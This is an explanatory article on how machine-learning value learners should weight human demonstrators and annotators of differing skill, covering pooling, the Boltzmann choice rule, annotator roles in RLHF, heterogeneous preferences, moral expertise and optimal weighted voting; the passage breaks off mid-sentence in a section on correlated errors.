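# How a value learner should weight human demonstrators of unequal skill

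## Learning from many demonstrators, and what pooling them does

A value learner is a machine-learning system that infers what to do, or what people want, from people's actions or choices. A robot that learns to fold towels from recordings of people folding them is a value learner, and so is a chatbot trained on people's votes between pairs of answers. A demonstrator is a person who performs a task and whose recorded actions the system learns from. An annotator compares or rates behaviour instead of performing it. Some papers call both teachers or experts.

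Demonstrators differ in skill, care and honesty, so someone has to decide how much each should count. The usual practice is to pool everyone's data and train on all of it. The case for giving some demonstrators more weight than others depends on four premises: the demonstrators share a standard of what counts as good, their differences in skill persist, those differences can be measured, and the measurements are accurate enough that using them works better than treating everyone alike.

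Large demonstration sets and annotation pools come from many people of mixed skill. For *COBALT* (2026), Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues collected more than 7,500 robot demonstrations in five days from over 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries, who steered the robots with their phones. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports that such novices typically move more slowly than experts, make more errors and produce less stable recordings. MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, has 227 annotators, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as a mixture of ordinary crowdworkers and people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

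### Policies, rewards and ways of learning them

A value learner produces a policy or a reward function, and often both. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. With the towel flat on the table, for example, a folding policy might grasp the near corner with probability 0.8 and the far corner with probability 0.2. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a language model's situation is the user's prompt and its action is the response. A reward function scores how good each situation or action is. A reward function for driving might add one point per kilometre covered and subtract a thousand for a collision.

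Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly, using ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrators' actions from the situations they were in. A cloned driving policy brakes at an amber light because the drivers in the recordings braked there. The method takes little computation, but *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) describes a serious weakness called covariate shift. The recordings cover only the situations that the demonstrators reached. The trained policy makes small errors that lead it into other situations, and it has no examples of how to get back.

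Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, then trains a policy to score well on it. If a driver always takes the longer road round a school, the learner may infer that driving past schools lowers the reward, and avoid them in a town the driver never visited. This method works better in unfamiliar situations, but Zare and colleagues note that it usually needs a lot of practice in the environment. They also note that infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The learner needs further assumptions to choose among them.

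Preference comparisons are easier for people to give than demonstrations. If an annotator shown an apple and a banana picks the apple, the learner infers that the apple probably has the higher reward. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two chatbot answers than to write an ideal one. The standard method for training chatbots starts with imitation of human-written answers, then fits a reward function to comparisons.

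### The Boltzmann choice rule

People sometimes pick the worse option, so the learner needs a model of how choices relate to what the chooser values. The most common is the Boltzmann choice rule. Write U(i) for the true value of item i. Then

Pr(i preferred to j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows, the person comes closer to picking the better one every time.

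*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an apple is worth 8 and a banana 2. The rule predicts that a person with β = 0.1 will pick the apple about 65% of the time, and a person with β = 0.5 about 95% of the time. If the fruits were only one point apart, the second person would pick the better one just 62% of the time. The rule predicts more mistakes when the options are close in value, which Freedman and colleagues think is probably why it has worked so well in practice.

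The same rule covers demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a comparison as a choice between two options that the person can see, and a demonstration as a choice among every sequence of actions the person could have performed. A demonstration can therefore rule out more reward functions than a comparison does, but it is riskier evidence because the learner has to guess what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues also justify the rule as the least committal description of a person who, on average, comes within some fixed margin of the best available reward. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

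The Boltzmann rule is the dominant model, but there are others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, in which the value of each option varies randomly and the person takes whichever looks best. Most applications of the Boltzmann rule use one fixed β for all the feedback. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption and find it in almost all deployed systems, even though the annotators behind those systems often disagree.

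### Pooling as a choice of weights

Suppose a learner clones the combined records of two people. In each situation one of them picks the right action 90% of the time and the other picks it 50% of the time. The policy that best fits the pool gives each action the frequency it has in the records. If the two supply equal amounts of data, the policy picks the right action with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

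If the weaker one supplies nine times as much, the result is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

Pooling demonstrations produces a weighted average of everyone's behaviour, with each person's share of the data as the weight. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) argue formally in *VILD* that standard imitation methods, applied to a mixed group, learn a policy that averages over the decisions of all the demonstrators. So pooling already weights people unequally, by how much they recorded, which may have little to do with how good they are.

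The loss looks worse on a long task. If a job requires ten correct steps and errors on different steps are independent, the better person finishes it 35% of the time. A policy that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes about 3% of the time, and one that gets each step right 54% of the time finishes about 0.2% of the time.

These figures assume a policy that reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A learner could instead always take the most common action. If the weaker person's mistakes are random slips, the right action is the most common one even at 54%, so with enough data the policy picks it every time. But this method can fail when the mistakes are habits. Suppose the weaker person is always right in half of the situations and always wrong, in the same way, in the other half. With equal amounts of data from each person, the right action has a frequency of 95% in the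 first half and 45% in the second, which still averages 70%. Taking the most common action is then right in only half of the situations, while copying the frequencies is right 70% of the time. The harm from pooling therefore depends on the kind of mistakes people make as well as their number.

A demonstrator's share of the weight can also vary from one situation to the next. If the expert never drops the cup, only the novice shows what to do with a dropped cup, so the novice has all the weight there, regardless of how much of the whole dataset each person contributed. The novice's recovery may be clumsy, but it may be the only example the learner has.

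Learning a reward from comparisons involves the same hidden weights. In the usual fitting procedure, as Liu and colleagues write it, each of n comparisons has weight 1/n, so an annotator who made a tenth of the comparisons gets a tenth of the influence. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, treat ordinary training as the special case in which every example has a weight of one. Using a single β for everyone has a similar effect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that varying β amounts to reweighting the observations, and the rule above shows why. When the learner rates two options equally, how far one comparison moves its estimate is proportional to β. A choice by someone with β = 2 moves the estimate twice as far as a choice by someone with β = 1, and a choice by someone with β = 0 does not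 move it at all.

### Equal weight per demonstration, or per person

Pooling gives each demonstration equal weight. To give each person equal weight, which is the kind of equality that matters for comparing people, the learner divides the weight of each demonstration by the number that person supplied. In the example, equal weight per person gives 70% no matter how many demonstrations the weaker demonstrator records.

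Giving each demonstration equal weight differs from giving each demonstrator equal weight whenever a few people contribute most of the demonstrations, which is common. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that in crowdsourced language datasets a few annotators create the vast majority of the examples. Volunteers wrote and edited about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages for the *Aya Dataset* (2024), and in 12 of those languages the five most active people contributed everything. One contributor misunderstood the format and submitted pieces of text with their continuations instead of questions with answers, so equal weight per demonstration would count that mistake 3,684 times, once for each of the person's entries in English, Somali and Standard Arabic.

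Giving each person equal total weight reduces the effective sample size. If the better demonstrator supplies 10 recordings and the weaker one 90, each of the 10 must count nine times as much as each of the 90. By the standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 100 recordings are then equivalent to only 36 equally weighted ones. An accident in one of the 10 also has nine times as much influence on what the learner copies. And the most prolific contributors may be the most practised, in which case equalizing the weights reduces the influence of the more skilled people. Weighting by person makes no difference within the Zulu or Sindhi data of the Aya project, because a single volunteer made all the contributions in each language.

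### Discard, down-weight, or model the errors

When one source is known or suspected to be worse than another, a learner can discard the worse source, give it less weight, or model its errors and learn from all its data.

The simplest approach is to discard poor demonstrations, though this also loses any good parts they contain. Agarwal and colleagues' platform logs how long each demonstration took, how far the robot's hand travelled and how jerky its motion was, and uses such measurements to filter out poor recordings automatically.

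Down-weighting keeps a weaker recording but multiplies its term in the training loss by a smaller number than better recordings get. Weights can apply to parts of a demonstration as well as to people. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) weight short stretches of action within a robot demonstration. They first train a model to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. A stretch with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, a stretch two standard deviations below average gets 0, and a stretch two above gets 1. A fumbled grasp then counts for little, while the correction that follows can count in full. On four tasks with a real robot arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 80% of trials on average, against 41% for plain behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations. These figures are rough, with 20 trials per task, but the gap is large and the weighted policy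 did better on all four tasks.

Driss and colleagues directly compared down-weighting examples with discarding them. They trained reward models on about 155,000 human preferences and tuned the weights to improve performance on a small, trusted set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons. Keeping every example and reweighting it gave a loss of 0.578 (lower is better) on unseen comparisons from the same field, while the best method that kept only the highest-scoring examples reached 0.619. In this case, at least, the discarded examples still contained useful information. However, the weights depended on thousands of trusted comparisons, which many projects don't have.

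Modelling the errors is the most ambitious of the three. It gives each demonstrator an expertise level, an estimate of how close their actions are to the best policy, either overall or in a given situation. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), a demonstrator at level 1 acts as the best policy would, and as the level falls towards 0 the actions become almost uniformly random. The learner estimates these levels together with a single policy shared by all demonstrators. Because the level can change with the situation, the learner can give full weight to a person's motorway driving even if that person parks badly.

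Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use a different model. Each person's records are a mixture: a fraction α comes from the best policy and the remaining 1 − α from a worse policy that all the demonstrators have in common. Their algorithm has to estimate the fractions, but a case with known fractions shows what such a model can buy. Take the two people from before, with α at 0.9 and 0.5, and let the worse policy always be wrong. That gives two equations in two unknowns, and the solution for the best policy is

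1.25 × (first person's frequencies) − 0.25 × (second person's frequencies).

For the right action this comes to 1.125 − 0.125 = 1, or 100%. Pooling gave 70%, and discarding the weaker person would give 90%. The model recovers a policy better than either teacher's by giving the weaker one a negative weight. That person's records show what the mistakes look like, and the learner subtracts them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both people make the same kinds of mistake. If the weaker person's errors all consist of one wrong action that the better person never takes, the formula assigns that action a probability of −12.5%, which is impossible and a sign that the model does not fit. The formula can also fail less visibly, because the subtraction treats every systematic difference between the two people as error, including anything the second person did differently on purpose.

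## Skill, values and standing: what a demonstration is evidence of

In short, the four premises of the case for unequal weights are:

1. The people share a standard.
2. Their differences in skill persist across tasks.
3. An outsider can measure those differences.
4. Weights estimated from limited data still beat equal weights.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 concern measurement, and more data can help with all of them. Premise 1 concerns what people are trying to do when they act or choose. If two people want different things, the learner cannot determine which one to follow by measuring precisely how well each gets what they want.

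### Ten expert drivers and ninety ordinary ones

Suppose a company trains a self-driving car on recordings of a hundred drivers. Ten are experts who like speed, and the other ninety are ordinary drivers who like a comfortable ride. If every driver counts equally, comfort outweighs speed by 90 to 10. If each expert counts ten times as much as an ordinary driver, speed outweighs comfort by 100 to 90. A cloned policy that copies the weighted frequencies would then drive fast about 53% of the time, and one that takes the action with the most weight would always drive fast.

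The experts' skill does not justify this result. They know better than the others how to hold a line through a bend or brake on a wet road, so the learner has good reason to weight them heavily on those points. But the ninety drive more slowly by choice, and skill at driving gives nobody a better claim to decide how the ride should feel.

In chess endgames, by contrast, computers have worked out the result under best play of essentially every position with seven or fewer pieces. Suppose ninety club players judge a certain rook ending to be a draw, and ten grandmasters judge it a win for White. All hundred are trying to answer the same question, and the computed tables show which group is wrong. Without the tables, an analyst who knew how accurate each player was could do better than a simple majority vote by weighting each judgment based on the log-odds of that player being right. Premise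 1 holds here, although there is still some room for taste when two moves both win, since one player may prefer the quicker and another the safer.

Most demonstrations mix skill with preference. A recording of an expert taking a bend shows both how to steer and how fast that expert likes to go. One weight per person cannot suit both. The company could learn car control mainly from the experts and the target speed from all hundred drivers. This division needs care, because disagreements about values often involve disagreements about facts. If the experts know that a habit of the other ninety causes skids, their better information about safety justifies giving them extra weight on that point.

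### Three roles for an annotator

The same problem arises with the annotators whose judgements train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why an annotator's judgement should change what a system does, and distinguishes three possible roles.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case, so a designer who disagrees with an annotator can overrule the annotator. In the evidence role, annotators supply information that the designers lack, either about a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or about a community's views, such as what it finds offensive. Designers who ignored them would be ignoring evidence. In the authority role, annotators help to decide what the system should do. Because they represent the wider population, their judgement gives designers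 a reason to comply even when the designers disagree. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. The authority belongs to the group rather than to any lone annotator, and the group gets it by being a random or representative sample, probably with the designers' consent as well.

Each role calls for a different way of choosing, checking and combining people:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their answers |
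|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' labels or with each other | The majority answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the subject | Agreement with each other | The majority answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement is suitable | Keep the share of people giving each answer |
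| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement is suitable | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Weighting annotators by skill makes sense when their judgements serve as evidence about a fact, because an annotator is then useful to the extent that they tend to be right. Designers who want an extension of their own judgement may also weight people unequally, but by how closely those people's judgements match their own. When a group of annotators serves as an authority, its standing comes from being representative, and weighting by skill undermines that. A legislature that gave its ten cleverest members ten votes each would represent the voters less well, even if its laws improved. Unequal weights can still be right in this role when they correct an unrepresentative sample, such as by giving young people extra weight if they are scarcer in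 the sample than in the population.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, though researchers seldom state them openly. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote of training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tested how often applicants for the annotation work agreed with the researchers, using 75% as a soft cut-off. Coyne reads this as extension. The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They banned a few people for very poor work but did not otherwise filter by agreement, and they selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the system. Coyne reads this as evidence. If so, the selection rule needs more support, because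 skill at writing subtle and varied dialogue may not go with good judgement about harm.

Both projects also included features suited to other annotator roles. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, which makes sense if the annotators are supplying evidence of their own. Bai and colleagues discussed hard cases with their workers in a shared chat channel, which mixed the designers' views into the evidence. Coyne calls this self-defeat, meaning one part of a design works against another, though he regards both instances as minor.

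Evidence and authority can support each other. A jury's verdict, for example, deserves respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picks jurors at random. Extension is incompatible with authority, because designers who remove everyone who disagrees with them also remove the independence that authority requires.

The right role depends mainly on what would make an answer correct. Coyne assigns drug doses to evidence about facts, offensiveness to evidence about a community's views, and a chatbot's tone of voice to extension, because the company is entitled to its own style. The evidence role is unsuitable where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Even when there is a fact, it does not always determine the role. Coyne assigns the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election to the authority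 role, because whether the system should speak about the result is a question of democratic legitimacy. He recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each, much as the car company could separate steering from speed.

### One reward function for a divided group

A learner cannot always avoid the question of whose values count by fitting one reward function to everybody's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that this can fail even if each person follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, because a mixture of Boltzmann choosers is not in general a Boltzmann chooser.

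The reason is that, under the Boltzmann rule, one person's log-odds of picking C over A equal their log-odds of picking B over A plus their log-odds of picking C over B. Averaging the choices of different people breaks this pattern. Suppose β = 1, one person values A, B and C at 0, 5 and 5, and another values them at 0, 0 and 5. Pooled equally, they pick B over A 75% of the time and C over B 75% of the time. A single Boltzmann chooser with those two rates would pick C over A 90% of the time, but this pair picks it 99% of the time, so no single set of values reproduces all three figures.

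In other cases, a single model fits the data perfectly but is still misleading. If half the drivers value a fast ride three points above a gentle one and the other half feel the reverse, their pooled choices split evenly. Drivers who did not care about speed would produce the same split, and so would drivers who chose at random (β = 0). From the pooled data alone, the learner cannot distinguish these three cases.

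Pooled choices can also hide how strongly people feel. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, nine people in ten value the first of two answers at 0.5 and the second at 1. The tenth also values the first at 0.5 but finds the second offensive and values it at −10. The second answer's average value is therefore −0.1, lower than the first's 0.5, yet it wins about 56% of comparisons. A population in which everyone mildly preferred the second answer could produce the same 56%, and the second answer would then have the higher average. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably rank options by their average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

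With unlimited data, the standard fitting methods instead rank options by Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an option to a randomly chosen alternative from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then varied the mix of alternatives. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. The comparisons were simulated from real survey answers, but they suggest the problem is not confined to contrived examples.

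Knowing something about who made each comparison helps a learner estimate the groups' average reward. Suppose one person from each group judges the same pair, and the learner keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. The odds of each unanimous verdict are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the groups' reward differences, which is the average difference multiplied by the number of groups. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three invented groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on anonymous labels. The drawback is that this method throws away every comparison on which the groups disagree.

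Shirali and colleagues treat the average reward, with everyone counted equally, as the natural target, and they write that unequal weights require "strong justifications". They mention disadvantage, but not skill, as a possible reason for extra weight. Their average still depends on skill, however, because the Boltzmann rule infers the strength of a person's preferences from how consistently the person chooses. Someone who answers carelessly therefore appears to have weak preferences and has less influence on the average.

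### Mistakes and differences in the same data

Mistakes and differences in values can look identical in pooled data, so a learner needs other information to separate them. The task itself provides some. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Manifest content, such as the number of times a name occurs in a document, is at one end. It has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Latent pattern content, such as the subject of an ambiguous photograph, is in the middle, and some disagreement about it is reasonable. Latent projective content, such as whether a remark is sexist, is at the other end. Annotators have to judge it from their own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll argue that their disagreements are worth keeping.

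They also warn against training people to agree. They recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by violence and aimed for high agreement among the coders. The coders agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

A question's place on the scale does not settle individual cases, because people also make slips on subjective questions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only labels that contradict the stated preference. It keeps differences of degree, as when one annotator grades a pair of answers good and normal and another grades the same pair good and bad. This leaves open the harder case, in which two annotators disagree about which answer is better.

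*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats such disagreement as label noise and estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%. A share that high is hard to interpret as error alone, since two evenly opposed groups would also produce labels that looked half wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also raises the possibility that some annotators had no preference and picked an answer only because the task required one, in which case their answers would be neither mistaken reports of their values nor evidence that their values differ.

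Annotators disagree a great deal in practice, and group differences explain only part of the disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, though that count includes differences of a single point on a five-point scale. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but people within each group also disagreed. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group tested, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

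Ali and colleagues also found that training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, so preserving disagreement may not explain the whole gain.

One way to separate error from difference is to estimate both together. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct label for each item. An annotator gives their group's label with a probability that measures their competence, and otherwise picks from a personal pattern of careless answers. The algorithm estimates the labels and competences that best explain the data. Annotators who often disagree with the overall majority therefore keep a high competence score if they agree with their own group, but get a low one if they disagree with both.

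The NUTMEG paper tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, an earlier method that assumes one correct label for everybody. An analyst using MACE could therefore mistake competent annotators who disagree for poor ones. However, the simulation followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, which favours NUTMEG. On real data, the method improved predictions of how groups would rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

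The method also needs many labels per item when a group is small. In the simulations, Ivey and colleagues reached 92% accuracy on a minority's views with five annotations per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but needed more than 15 for the same accuracy when it made up 10%. The analyst also has to choose in advance which groups matter. If the analyst had sorted the hundred drivers by age, and the experts were of all ages, the experts' taste for speed would look like carelessness.

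### Whether anyone is an expert in values

The drivers disagreed about comfort, and each person is usually the best judge of their own comfort. Moral questions may be different. If some answers about what people owe each other are correct, some people may be better than others at finding them, and premise 1 could hold for values after all.

Many philosophers doubt claims of moral expertise. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* sorts the doubts into three kinds: that there is nothing to know in morality, that nobody is better placed than anyone else to know it, and that ordinary people could not identify the experts if there were any. Many also resist moral deference, which means accepting someone's moral judgement because that person is reliable, without grasping the reasons for it. An annotator's vote comes without reasons, so a value learner that gives it extra weight because of the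 annotator's record is deferring in this sense.

*A Plea for Moral Deference* (Sreenivasan, 2015) defends deferring to other people's moral judgment. The objection Sreenivasan considers most basic is that moral truths are open to everyone, so there can be no moral elite. He replies that such universal access would either be a huge coincidence or mean that morality somehow depends on what people are able to grasp, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that morality is objective. He adds that the objection fails even if everyone has the same capacity for moral knowledge, since people do not develop that capacity equally. Children have less moral knowledge than their parents, and it would be odd if the whole gap vanished on the day they came of age.

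In Sreenivasan's main example, a man has a poor cousin coming to stay and does not know whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks his friend Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she tells him that offering a place on another friend's couch is enough. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with taking her word for it. The example depends on the man already knowing that Gina is reliable. Sreenivasan can stipulate this because his question is whether deference would be acceptable, but someone training a value learner would have to establish it.

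Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that moral experts exist. Before making a hard decision, such as how much to give to charity, people usually gather information, weigh considerations and talk to others. They do this because they expect to judge better afterwards, so they already treat their better-prepared future selves as more reliable. Moral philosophers have had far more of this preparation, as well as training in argument and access to other people's objections. Lohmar concludes that they are more reliable than the average person on moral questions, though he does not claim that they are as reliable as doctors or engineers are in their fields.

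The argument makes it plausible that reflection helps, but provides no way to measure how much. We can check a chess player's judgement against a table of solved positions, but we have no comparable test for a philosopher's conclusion about charity. Lohmar acknowledges that philosophers may have biases and expects debate among them to correct the worst, but debate is less likely to correct a bias that most participants share. Philosophers also disagree widely, so a learner that trusted them would still have to choose among them.

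In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) denies that philosophers are moral experts, but he does not accept philosophers' disagreement or the difficulty of identifying experts as grounds for scepticism. Neither point shows that moral expertise is impossible. The difficulty of identifying experts still matters in practice for someone setting weights, because they cannot justify giving extra weight to an expert nobody can identify.

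Coyne argues that people exposed to a harm may foresee it when outsiders do not, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know. A wheelchair user, for example, may know more than an ethicist about how a delivery robot could block a pavement. Such knowledge is a form of expertise about values, or at least about facts that matter greatly to values, and it favours a varied group of annotators over a highly credentialled one.

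Even a proven moral expert's judgment would count only as evidence. Lohmar notes that identifying experts would not by itself show that people ought to defer to them, since people could instead treat an expert's belief as one piece of evidence among others. On contested moral questions, a system's answers need political legitimacy as well as good evidence. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a written list of principles currently provide too little of either. Better estimates of who judges well could improve the evidence but would not give those people a right to decide for everyone else.

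## The best weights when each person's competence is known

If several people share a standard and the learner knows exactly how good each of them is at meeting it, finding the best weights is a probability problem with an exact solution. Nobody has such complete knowledge in practice, but practical methods are meant to approximate this solution.

### Yes-or-no judgements

The oldest result, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, concerns equal weights. It assumes that everyone in a group is right with the same probability p and that their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half. With p = 0.6, a majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time, among seven 71%, and among 101 about 98%. It takes about 40 such people to match one person who is right 90% of the time.

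When people differ in competence, Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine their votes. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. A person who is right with probability p votes yes with probability p if the answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if the answer is no. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds on yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. If errors are independent, the learner can multiply the factors from all the voters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each yes vote adds

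w = log(p / (1 − p))

and each no vote subtracts it. The learner makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the likelier answer, which is yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority vote, with each person's log-odds of being right as the weight.

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman report in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) that Shapley proved it independently in 1979, then learned that it had already appeared in work on pattern recognition and automata.

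With natural logarithms, a person who is right half the time has a weight of 0. The weight rises to 1.10 for someone who is right 75% of the time, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% adds slightly more weight than going from 50% to 90%. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, an idea that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies to misleading annotators.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with five people whose chances of being right are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority vote, which counts everyone equally, is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong judge alone. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for each strong judge and 0.41 for each weak one, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time.

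The three weak judges have a combined weight of 1.22, which is less than that of one strong judge. When the strong judges agree, they decide the result. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three breaks the tie. That majority is right with probability 0.648, so the group's accuracy is

0.9² + (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) × 0.648 = 0.81 + 0.117 = 0.927.

The weighted vote and the simple majority differ only when all three weak judges oppose both strong ones. In that case, the strong pair is 24 times as likely to be right as the weak three. Weighting each person by accuracy would produce a tie, because 0.9 + 0.9 equals 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6.

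Each log-odds weight depends only on that person's own competence, so it stays the same whatever group the person joins. The exact weights often make no difference to the group's decision. Shapley and Grofman note that weights of 0.26 for each strong judge and 0.16 for each weak one would give the same decision in every case. But a modest change in competence can change the best rule. With three people at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. That rule is right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a majority vote. If the first person improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time.

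How much weighting helps depends on how unequal the people are. If everyone is equally competent, the weights are equal and Condorcet's simple majority is the best rule. For independent judges who are only slightly better than chance, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that the advantage of log-odds weights, measured by a standard upper bound on the error rate, grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that the weighted vote's error is small exactly when the sum of (p − ½) × w over all voters is large. A person with p = 0.9 adds 0.88 to this sum, while a person with p = 0.6 adds only 0.04.

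If one answer is more likely beforehand, the learner adds the log of the prior odds to the sum and leaves the individual weights alone. If a person is more reliable on one answer than on the other, their yes and no votes need different weights. For example, if an annotator flags nearly every message as abusive, their decision not to flag one is stronger evidence than another flag.

### Numerical estimates

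Suppose two driving instructors estimate the highest safe speed for a bend. Neither has a general tendency to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The variance here is the average squared error. If the first estimate has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Each person's weight should therefore be proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of their error variance, and the same rule holds for any number of people.

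If two instructors make independent errors with variances 1 and 4, an equal average of their answers has variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the better instructor's 1. An equal average of two instructors is worse than the better one alone whenever the other's variance is more than three times as large. Inverse-variance weights, here 0.8 and 0.2, reduce the variance to 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. Inverse-variance weighting also applies to demonstrations. If each recorded steering angle is the best angle plus an independent random error, the learner should weight each recording by the inverse of that demonstrator's error variance.

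Weighting cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If both instructors overestimate by 5 km/h, every weighted average of their estimates is also 5 km/h too high on average.

### When people make the same mistakes

Demonstrators who had the same teacher may have the same bad habits, so their errors are not independent. Write ρ for the correlation between two people's errors. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the formulas, which go back to work on forecasting by Bates and Granger in 1969. The variance becomes

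V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

and the best weight for the first person is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

For the two instructors with variances of 1 and 4, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Better judge's weight | Weaker judge's weight | Variance with these weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
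| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The weaker judge's best weight is zero when the correlation equals the better judge's standard deviation divided by the weaker judge's, which here is 1/2, and negative when the correlation is higher. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the better instructor says 60 km/h and the weaker one says 66. Their errors usually go in the same direction and the weaker instructor's are usually larger, so both have probably guessed too high. The best weights, 1.33 and −0.33, give 58 km/h, which is below both estimates.

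Radchenko and colleagues warn that negative weights are unstable when two judges are very similar. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1 and the correlation is 0.95, the best weights are 1.375 for the better judge and −0.375 for the other. These weights give a variance of 0.98, compared with 1 for the better judge alone. An analyst who confused the two judges would swap the weights and get a variance of 1.35, so the possible loss is about 20 times the possible gain. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations and weighting forecasts by past accuracy, and that later comparisons supported this approach.

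Correlation also limits the benefit of adding more people. If J equally good judges all have errors that correlate at ρ, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives their worth in independent judges as

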